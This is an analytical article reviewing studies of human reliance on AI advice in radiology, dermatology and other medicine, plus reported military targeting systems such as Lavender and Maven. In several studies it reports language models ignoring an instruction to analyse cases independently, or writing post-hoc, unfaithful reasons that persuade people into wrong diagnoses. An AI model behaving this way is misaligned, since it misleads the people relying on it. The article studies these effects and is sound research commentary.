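The effect of timing was weaker for findings that needed immediate care, where it could do the most harm. For these findings, AI-first radiologists agreed with 67% of the AI's flags and human-first radiologists with 65%. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs to be replicated.

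Human-first radiologists hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised only about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. In effect, the experiment compared radiologists who used an AI with radiologists who mostly ignored it. The human-first group may have wanted to avoid the effort of reopening finished cases, or may have anchored on their own answers. They also rated the AI as much less helpful for speed than the other group did, although both groups took about the same time.

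When radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the AI-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the human-first group. These figures are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, AI-first radiologists may treat a disagreement as a reason to check, while human-first radiologists may already consider the case finished.

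### Making people think before they see the advice

Earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which deciding first slightly improved predictions and another in which it made no difference. A third, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think about a decision as they make it.

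In one experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them decide first, wait 30 seconds for the AI, or click a button to see its advice.

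| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, though people using them still did much worse on the misleading cases than people with no AI. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% as calculated from the table.

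Showing the advice at once therefore raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 19 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, showing advice at once and the forcing designs would produce equal accuracy if the AI were right roughly 79% of the time. If forcing had only made people less likely to follow advice, this break-even point would have been close to their unaided accuracy of 42%. The higher figure suggests that forcing helped people tell good advice from bad. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would still have done better seeing the advice at once.

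Buçinca and colleagues reported the three designs together and found no significant differences among them. The results therefore support making people think before they see advice, but only weakly support making them commit to an answer. A short delay might work as well, and it wouldn't leave the operator with a recorded answer to defend.

### A second opinion from an AI that has seen the first

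Everett and colleagues compared AI-first and human-first designs with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The 27 in the AI-first group could use the AI from the start. The 43 in the human-first group first answered each case using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then revised or kept their answers. In both groups, the AI could produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's.

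AI-first physicians scored 85% on average and human-first physicians 82%. The 95% interval for this 3-point difference runs from about 2 points worse to 8 points better for the AI-first group, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

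With conventional resources alone, physicians scored 75%. This figure comes from the human-first group's answers before they saw the AI's, so part of their rise to 82% could come from taking a second look at the case. A second look can't explain the AI-first group's advantage over the same baseline. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians working with it.

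Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it did, they took 29 sessions from each group, covering two of the cases, and compared the AI's lists with the human-first physicians' answers.

| | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses on the AI's list | 3% | 48% |
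| All of the physician's next steps on the AI's list | 24% | 52% |

An independent AI would have listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in about 1 of 29 sessions, compared with 14 of 29 when the AI had read the physician's answers. The other 13 matches probably arose because the AI had read those answers, so a physician who felt reassured by a complete match would mostly have been seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

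A second opinion is valuable because it may include something the first doctor missed. If the AI copies the physician's diagnoses, its agreement is little evidence that the physician is right, and the copied diagnoses may push better ones off a list of five. The AI's advice in this trial was closer to a commentary on the physician's answer than to a second opinion, but it still had some value, since scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

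The sample was small, the model was old, and the researchers decided on this check after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. But the remedy is simple and doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The software can send the AI the case alone, store its answer, and only then show it what the physician wrote.

### The price of a human-first rule

A human-first rule adds little time in some settings, and Fogliato and colleagues found no difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, human-first physicians took 57 seconds longer per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes, and the difference was not significant. It rose to a significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six human-first physicians who had not followed the instructions. That delay would usually be acceptable in a hospital, but not for a Patriot crew with a minute to identify an aircraft.

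The larger problem is that operators discount good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles before seeing the answer of an AI that they knew was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy then rose from 37% to 50%, a third of the way to the AI's. In another experiment by the same researchers, people who saw the AI's answer from the start scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, close to the AI's 60%, while people without AI scored 25%. The comparison between the experiments is loose because the participants and puzzles differed, but the gap is large.

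The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt conflicting advice. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale cut the odds by about 42%. Their confidence was a poor reason to discount the advice, because they rated it at 3.7 out of 5 on average while getting most of the puzzles wrong.

Requiring operators to record a judgement before they see the AI's advice is easiest to justify where they are at least as accurate as the AI, or where a mistaken "yes" does much more harm than a missed opportunity. It also lets an institution track how often operators change their judgement after seeing the advice, and whether those changes are for the better. An institution that wants only this information could ask for a first judgement on a random sample of cases and show the advice immediately on the rest.

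Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping the AI-first design but asking radiologists for written reasons when they reject confident advice on a critical finding. This could backfire by giving tired radiologists a new reason to agree, even when the AI is wrong, if they can agree with a click but must write a paragraph to disagree.

Their other suggestion, a second radiologist's opinion, would also suit a human-first design. The radiologist and the AI would answer separately, and a colleague who had seen neither answer would settle the disagreements, so the use of good advice would no longer depend on the first radiologist's willingness to back down. In the veterinary experiment, human-first radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on roughly one finding in eight, or about four per X-ray. That is too many to send to a colleague, so a hospital would have to limit the rule to the findings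 most dangerous to get wrong.

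## Explanations in images, similar cases and written reasons

A second radiologist can settle a disagreement between a colleague and an AI, but they are scarce. An explanation from the software costs almost nothing, and operators who can see why the AI gave its answer may work out who is mistaken. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, although nobody had shown that they do. She and several other researchers have since tested this with clinicians.

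### How software produces an explanation

| Format | What the operator sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Colours over the parts of an image that counted most towards the answer | A calculation inside the image model |
| Box | A rectangle around a suspicious area | A model trained to locate findings |
| Similar cases | Earlier images that resemble the new one | A search through a library of labelled images |
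| Important factors | The patient's measurements that counted most | A calculation on the model's inputs |
| Rival diagnoses | Several possible diagnoses, often with a short argument for each | A language model |
| Written reasons | A few sentences in support of one answer | A language model |
| Step-by-step reasoning | A longer argument that works through the evidence | A language model told to explain its steps |

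Many medical heatmaps come from a method called Grad-CAM. An image model condenses a picture into a coarse grid and records how strongly each of many visual patterns appears in each cell. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the grids for the different patterns. For each pattern, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the AI's diagnosis would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger, and averages this over the grid to get a weight, w. The heatmap is then

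max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …),

which keeps only the areas that count in favour of the diagnosis. The software stretches this grid over the original picture.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues used an X-ray model with a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covered about 2% of the image. A map that coarse can direct a doctor to the lower right lung but can't outline a hairline fracture. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions and other heatmaps can change a lot when the image changes slightly. A heatmap also shows only a location, so a bright patch over the lung is as consistent with an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia as with a correct one.

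Software finds similar cases by turning each image into a list of numbers and picking the library images whose lists are closest. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested a version that showed only images with the same label as the AI's prediction. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the user would see only pictures of melanomas, even if the closest matches in the library were harmless moles. Showing the nearest cases whatever their diagnosis would be a better check, because a user who saw that six of the ten nearest were harmless would have a reason to doubt the AI.

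Written reasons can have very little to do with how the model reached its answer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, one model made the diagnosis and a different one, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons afterwards. The text was therefore an argument for the first model's diagnosis and couldn't show how that model had reached it. Kayser and colleagues used a single model for both tasks, but it too chose its answer first and then wrote text to go with it.

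Step-by-step reasoning could be closer to the real process. A language model writes one word after another, so steps it writes before the answer can influence the answer, though they may still leave out what mattered most. But the steps don't always come first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which GPT-4 was told to diagnose a patient and explain step by step. It gave the diagnosis first, an eye cancer that had spread, and then listed the evidence, so the steps it wrote can't have led to the diagnosis.

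### Persuading the operator or exposing a mistake

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Kayser and colleagues add a third property, correctness, which is whether the explanation's information about the case is true.

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from signs of old age in a patient's bones. A faithful explanation would point to the bones and expose the fault. A written explanation citing cloudy patches in the lungs would be more plausible, and might be correct if the patient had such patches, but it would hide the fault. A doctor treating this patient mostly needs correct information, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the model needs a faithful explanation, because the model may wrongly diagnose pneumonia in an older patient with clear lungs.

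Kayser and colleagues sort explanations into four kinds:

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer right | Convincing | Confusing |
| AI's answer wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

Explanations help in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases and do harm in the other two. They therefore help operators catch mistakes only if they are noticeably worse when the answer is wrong, much as a confidence figure has to be lower on wrong answers. Explanations that are equally good whether the answer is right or wrong only make people more likely to follow the recommendation.

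In the experiment, 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists each judged 80 cases: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with text and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. The combination was the most useful format overall. The heatmap may help readers check the text. For example, they might doubt a sentence about the left lung if the heatmap highlights the right one.

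Much of the research can't show whether explanations persuade clinicians or help them detect errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies measured safety, which improved in two and worsened in two. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it could measure the benefit of explanations but not the harm they might do when the advice is wrong. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, another 2026 review, covered 20 studies, none of which examined whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

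### Heatmaps that showed the fault

In Jabbour's experiment, more than 450 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with advice from either a standard AI model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some also saw a heatmap. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that diagnosed pneumonia partly from age. The heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, which gave clinicians a fair chance to catch the fault, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

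| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmap recovered 2.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. It doesn't show that they are useless either, because a gain of 7 points, which is within the interval, would have undone most of the damage.

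These heatmaps were "revealing" as Kayser and colleagues use the term, but they didn't reliably help. To use one, a clinician has to notice that the bright area is in the wrong place and conclude that the diagnosis is unsupported. A clinician who assumes that the model has detected something subtle, or that heatmaps are always a bit off, will keep the diagnosis.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared a heatmap with a stated diagnosis. The researchers asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants answered alone, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence percentage.

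| Accuracy | Alone | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap helped neither group much. On images that contained an abnormality, it significantly reduced accuracy, which recovered once the diagnosis appeared. A plausible explanation is that participants saw the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, so they knew which areas the model had relied on but not whether it had detected an abnormality there.

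Students said they had changed their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps and 32.7% of diagnoses, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for qualified radiographers. The comparison between heatmaps and diagnoses is weak because participants always saw the diagnosis last, after looking at the images several times. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and over 40% of participants used a phone, on which a small fracture is easy to miss.

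### Boxes and similar cases

Another experiment, run in 2022, compared two visual explanations. In it, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supported the advice. Others saw a typical example of the suggested condition beside the patient's X-ray.

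| Correct diagnoses | Boxes | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes were significantly better than similar cases when the AI was right, by 7.5 points. They were 2.5 points worse when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that boxes do better overall if the AI is right more than 25% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the loss extends to about 11 points, which would raise the break-even point to 59%, still below the simulated AI's 75% accuracy. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either format was better than none.

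Physicians spent about four seconds less on advice with boxes. Boxes also made them agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it. However, a marked spot is quicker to check than a whole second X-ray, so some of the speed could come from easier checking. The faster agreement with wrong advice suggests that any checking wasn't very effective.

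Each piece of advice had a random confidence figure between 65% and 94%. When the AI was right, boxes helped non-radiologists more than similar cases did only if the figure was 80% or higher, and helped radiologists more only if it was below 80%. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence sway non-experts, while experts are sceptical of similar cases shown with low confidence. But the researchers had also drawn tighter boxes and picked clearer example images for the high-confidence advice, so the physicians may have been responding to the pictures rather than the percentages.

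An earlier experiment with 223 physicians compared X-ray advice with and without visual annotations, as described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that the annotations improved accuracy for non-radiologists but not for radiologists. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment could not test whether annotations would also have led non-radiologists into more mistakes when the advice was wrong.

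### Reasons for a dose

Nagendran and colleagues studied treatment, where there is often no agreed right answer. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases. For each case, they received either no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the measurements that had most influenced them.

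The AI's suggestion changed the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour without the list and by 85 with it. It changed the dose of the blood-pressure drug by the same amount with and without the list. The explanation had no detectable effect beyond the suggestion's own. Doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with the list and 79 without it, so they can't have studied the list for long.

Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that asked its doctors which explanation format they find useful could therefore learn little about how the format affects their prescribing. The experiment also can't show whether the AI's influence was good for patients, because the cases had no correct dose.

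Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox: AI is valuable partly because it can find patterns that people miss, but a faithful explanation of such a pattern may seem implausible to a doctor. A developer could make the explanation more familiar and so more persuasive, but it would then no longer describe what the model did.

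### Written reasons for lay people

Xu and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of explanation formats. They asked 623 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis, which was right for 10 of the 12 images, and its confidence figure. Depending on their group, participants also saw a heatmap, similar images, reasons written by GPT-4V, or nothing more.

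People were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much accuracy changed with each format, and how often the AI has to be right for that format to beat the prediction alone.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images | Break-even against bare prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | – |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 44% |
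| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 51% |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 58% |

Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points (13.4 − 8.6) when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points (21.1 − 14.6) when it was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is right about 58% of the time (6.5/(4.8 + 6.5)), which is the break-even point. The AI was right 83% of the time, so the reasons raised accuracy by about 3 points overall. The differences between formats in overall accuracy were not significant, so the break-even points are rough, especially the one for heatmaps.

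The gain probably came from persuasion rather than better judgement, because written reasons increased the benefit and the harm by similar factors, about 1.6 and 1.4. People mostly followed the AI more, which helped because the AI was better than they were.

The quality of the reasons mattered little. Three dermatologists scored all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation scored poorly, people given written reasons still did better than those given heatmaps or similar images, by about 12 and 9 points respectively. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's uneven halves as evidence. A lay person can see that the halves differ but can't judge whether this is enough for a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident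 tone, so more cautious reasons might have misled people less.

If missing a melanoma is ten times as harmful as sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor, and written reasons have the same gain and loss whichever diagnosis the AI gives, the break-even point for advice that a mole is harmless rises to 65/(4.8 + 65), or 93%. An app could then reasonably give written reasons when it advises a visit to the doctor and omit them when it advises against one.

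### The physicians in the dermatology study

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. The physicians could list up to three possibilities. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 with written reasons. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, also reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. But the difference between the two conditions wasn't significant, and the preprint's 95% interval runs from 21 points worse with reasons to 4 points better.

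Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, but this doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that medical expertise acts as a firewall. Without the AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who would have got a case wrong anyway loses no accuracy by copying the AI's wrong answer. If every physician had copied every mistake, their accuracy could have dropped by only about 11.5 points, compared with about 70 for the lay people if they did equally well on all images.

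The same problem affects the finding about timing. In the AI-first groups, participants answered with the advice on the screen and then reconsidered without it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians deferred more to advice they saw first, particularly when it came with written reasons. The preprint reports an increase of 19 points with written reasons.

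This study classed physicians as "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. Each physician had only two or three such cases, so one who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 70% to 80% chance of being classed as deferential. The 19-point difference between the AI-first and human-first groups may still reflect real deference, since both groups faced the same difficulty. But after the second answer, the order made no significant difference to accuracy for physicians or lay people.

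Written reasons did appear to make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI. If this holds up in practice, written reasons could help a primary care physician decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, even if they don't improve the diagnosis.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

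Spitzer and colleagues found a clearer benefit from written reasons. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with arguments, or step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis.

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more often than those given the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more often than those given the list (3.2 to 16.3). The standard answers also often included a brief rationale, but they averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step answers.

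But asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave the standard answer. When it listed possible diagnoses, the right one came first in 13 cases and second in another three.

The extra right answer could explain a good part of the 7.2 points. About nine in ten radiologists followed a right answer. The extra one would therefore add about 4.5 points to average accuracy if no radiologist would have solved that case after a wrong answer, and about 1 point if seven in ten would have.

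Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the AI's accuracy. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times those with the standard answer. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 90% with the standard answer, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, against 78% for radiologists working alone. The percentages suggest that there were only eight such cases and that the AI was right on nearly all of them, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether reasoning exposes mistakes.

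How often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI is better evidence on that point. For the list, the table shows how often they gave the first diagnosis listed.

| | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, explanation correct | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| AI right, explanation flawed | 81% | 75% | 94% |
| AI wrong, explanation correct | 25% | 63% | No cases |
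| AI wrong, explanation flawed | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues' claim that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's errors is true in comparison with the list but not with the standard answer. Radiologists repeated about 30% of the AI's mistakes with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the standard answer. Step-by-step reasoning had its clearest advantage over the standard answer when the AI gave the right diagnosis but a flawed explanation. In those cases, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning agreed with the AI 94% of the time, which suggests that they found the argument persuasive or missed the flaw.

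Doctors did worst with the list when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes doctors feel that nothing is missing. Doctors may also treat the first option as a recommendation, as people can with any ranked list. But the formats were wrong about different cases, so part of the gap may be because some mistakes were harder to recognise than others.

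### Why the two studies disagree

In these studies, with an AI that was right about 80% of the time, adding reasons raised overall accuracy by about 3 points for lay people and 7 for radiologists. When the AI was wrong, reasons made lay people much more likely to follow it but made little difference to radiologists.

Expertise is the obvious explanation, and other research supports it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions) by 2.8 points compared with using an AI that gave none. But the primary care physicians seemed to do worse with written reasons than without, despite their medical training. The relevant expertise may be knowledge of the particular task, which these physicians had little of.

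The tasks also measure mistakes differently. Lay people had two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right. Physicians and radiologists had to think of the right diagnosis themselves, so they could reject a wrong answer and still be wrong. Accuracy is therefore a good measure of over-reliance for the lay people but a poor one for the physicians. The radiologists' rate of agreement with wrong answers avoids this problem.

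Some reasons are easier to check than others, which is the most useful explanation for a designer. In the eye-cancer case, GPT-4 cited years of blindness in one eye and masses in the liver. Both facts were in the case description, and a radiologist knows which diseases could cause them. The lay people had to judge vague visual features such as an irregular border, and the written reasons may have changed what they saw. The source data in the Israeli targeting experiment would help in the same way only if soldiers could judge the sources.

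Lay people can sometimes use an explanation to catch a mistake when they have something they can read for themselves. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, which used radiology reports, some people who had answered wrongly on their own switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, presumably because they noticed that the explanation didn't support the prediction.

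Neither Xu and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues varied how easy the reasons were to check, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A direct test would give two groups of radiologists the same AI answers, with reasons that cite facts on the screen for one group and only general impressions for the other. If the explanation is right, the first group should reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

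### Good arguments for wrong answers

Better-written reasons may not solve the problem. In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had 10 readers evaluate 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5 was right 76% of the time working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the older GPT-4o was right 27% of the time working from the images.

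Higher-quality reasons cut the odds that readers would reject a right suggestion by 21%, but raised the odds that they would accept a wrong one by 71%. If readers initially rejected 40% of right suggestions and accepted 40% of wrong ones, better reasons would lower the first rate to about 35% and raise the second to about 53%. With these invented starting rates, and assuming that readers who reject a wrong suggestion always find the right diagnosis, better reasons would improve overall diagnostic accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy is above that threshold, while GPT-4o's is well below it.

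Expertise helped here too, cutting the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%, but a good argument could still persuade readers who had it. In one case, the model mistook a benign type of tumour for a cancer called synovial sarcoma. Its reasons scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five agreed with the model after it gave the right diagnosis with reasons that scored 5.

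However, the quality of the reasons varied with the case, so these results don't prove that better reasons caused more mistakes. When a tumour looks like a sarcoma but isn't one, a model can write a convincing argument for the wrong diagnosis, and readers might have made the same mistake without any AI. To separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the case, researchers could show readers the same scan with the same wrong diagnosis, giving some a strong argument and others a weak one.

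## Evidence from real and realistic operations

Most of the experiments so far used invented cases, where mistakes harmed nobody. Clinicians and officers face real consequences, have little time, use the same software every day and may have to answer for errors. Any of these conditions could change how much framing affects their choices.

Real stakes should make operators check more and defer less, at least when they have evidence of their own. Time pressure should push them towards whatever takes the least effort, such as approving a target with one click or closing an alert unread. With repetition, people may stop checking a system they have seen succeed hundreds of times, or stop reading alerts from one that often raises false alarms. Personal liability could make deference either more or less likely, because a doctor who will answer for an error has a reason to check the advice, but also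 a reason not to be on record as having ignored it.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One source described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. According to Ynet, the army had approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample of its results and concluding that the system was 90% accurate.

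Checking that a target is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. If this account is right, nearly every man Lavender marked wrongly would have passed the check, regardless of how the screen presented his name.

The Israeli military rejected the account in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) treats the two accounts as partly compatible, since a unit in a hurry may not carry out an examination that a directive requires.

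The Washington Post's later, longer investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), drew on interviews with more than a dozen people. In the version the NZ Herald carried, sources said that Lavender gave each person a percentage score for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group, which contradicts the military's denial. They said that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. But two of them said that the army had cut the required human-derived intelligence from two pieces to one at the start of the war, and a soldier said that some troops attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

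Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they conclude that the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The investigation gives good reason to doubt that 20 seconds was the norm, but it also supports the more serious part of the original account, that soldiers sometimes skipped the checks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and showing how often soldiers skipped the checks would require approval logs.

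Even if the reports are all accurate, they don't show that the software's presentation made officers defer to it, because commanders had also loosened the rules on corroboration. An intelligence reservist told the London Review of Books that his superiors "wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards". RUSI attributes the hurried reviews to automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue.

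The number of names doesn't seem to have forced such short checks either. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked 12 hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on each of 30,000 names in a little over four days. This is only a rough estimate because they had other work, but it suggests that the checks were short because of priorities as well as the number of names.

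Two details in the Post's investigation do concern framing. One unit used software to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings. The software used phones to estimate how many people were in a district, divided that by the number thought to live there, and showed a green light if the result was 25% or less. A commander then decided whether to bomb. For a block with 80 residents, green could mean that 20 people were still at home, plus any children without phones. Commanders might decide differently if they saw "up to 20 people" instead of a green light, but nobody has tested this.

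Intelligence reports also did not tell senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. In the Israeli targeting experiment, soldiers were more reluctant to approve a strike when they knew the information came from a machine, a reluctance commanders can't show if they don't know the source.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The American Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps using Maven before 2026 needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

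Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's model Claude. They give a hypothetical example of a system that shows a targeting team a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. The analyst picks a target and the system proposes ways to strike it. Maven's own screen may differ. A display like this would combine a ranking, a confidence figure and a recommended action, so data from its use could not separate their effects unless these features were deliberately varied.

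The reported speed measures how fast information reaches a commander, not how long the commander then spends on it. Saving hours of staff work could give commanders more time to consider each target, or let the staff send them more targets. Having 20 people do the work of 2,000 also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake before it reaches the commander.

### Trainee officers at a simulated gun

Researchers can observe behaviour more closely in a simulation. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers control a remote weapon with a mouse. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers. Trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some strangers had a gun and others had a phone or camera.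 The AI labels on these objects were correct, incorrect or absent.

The labels made no significant difference to whether participants decided correctly, although the task was hard enough for labels to help. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that in one set of clips, participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only 29% of the time when he had a camera. That means they usually shot the man with the camera, and a label correctly identifying the object did not reliably stop them.

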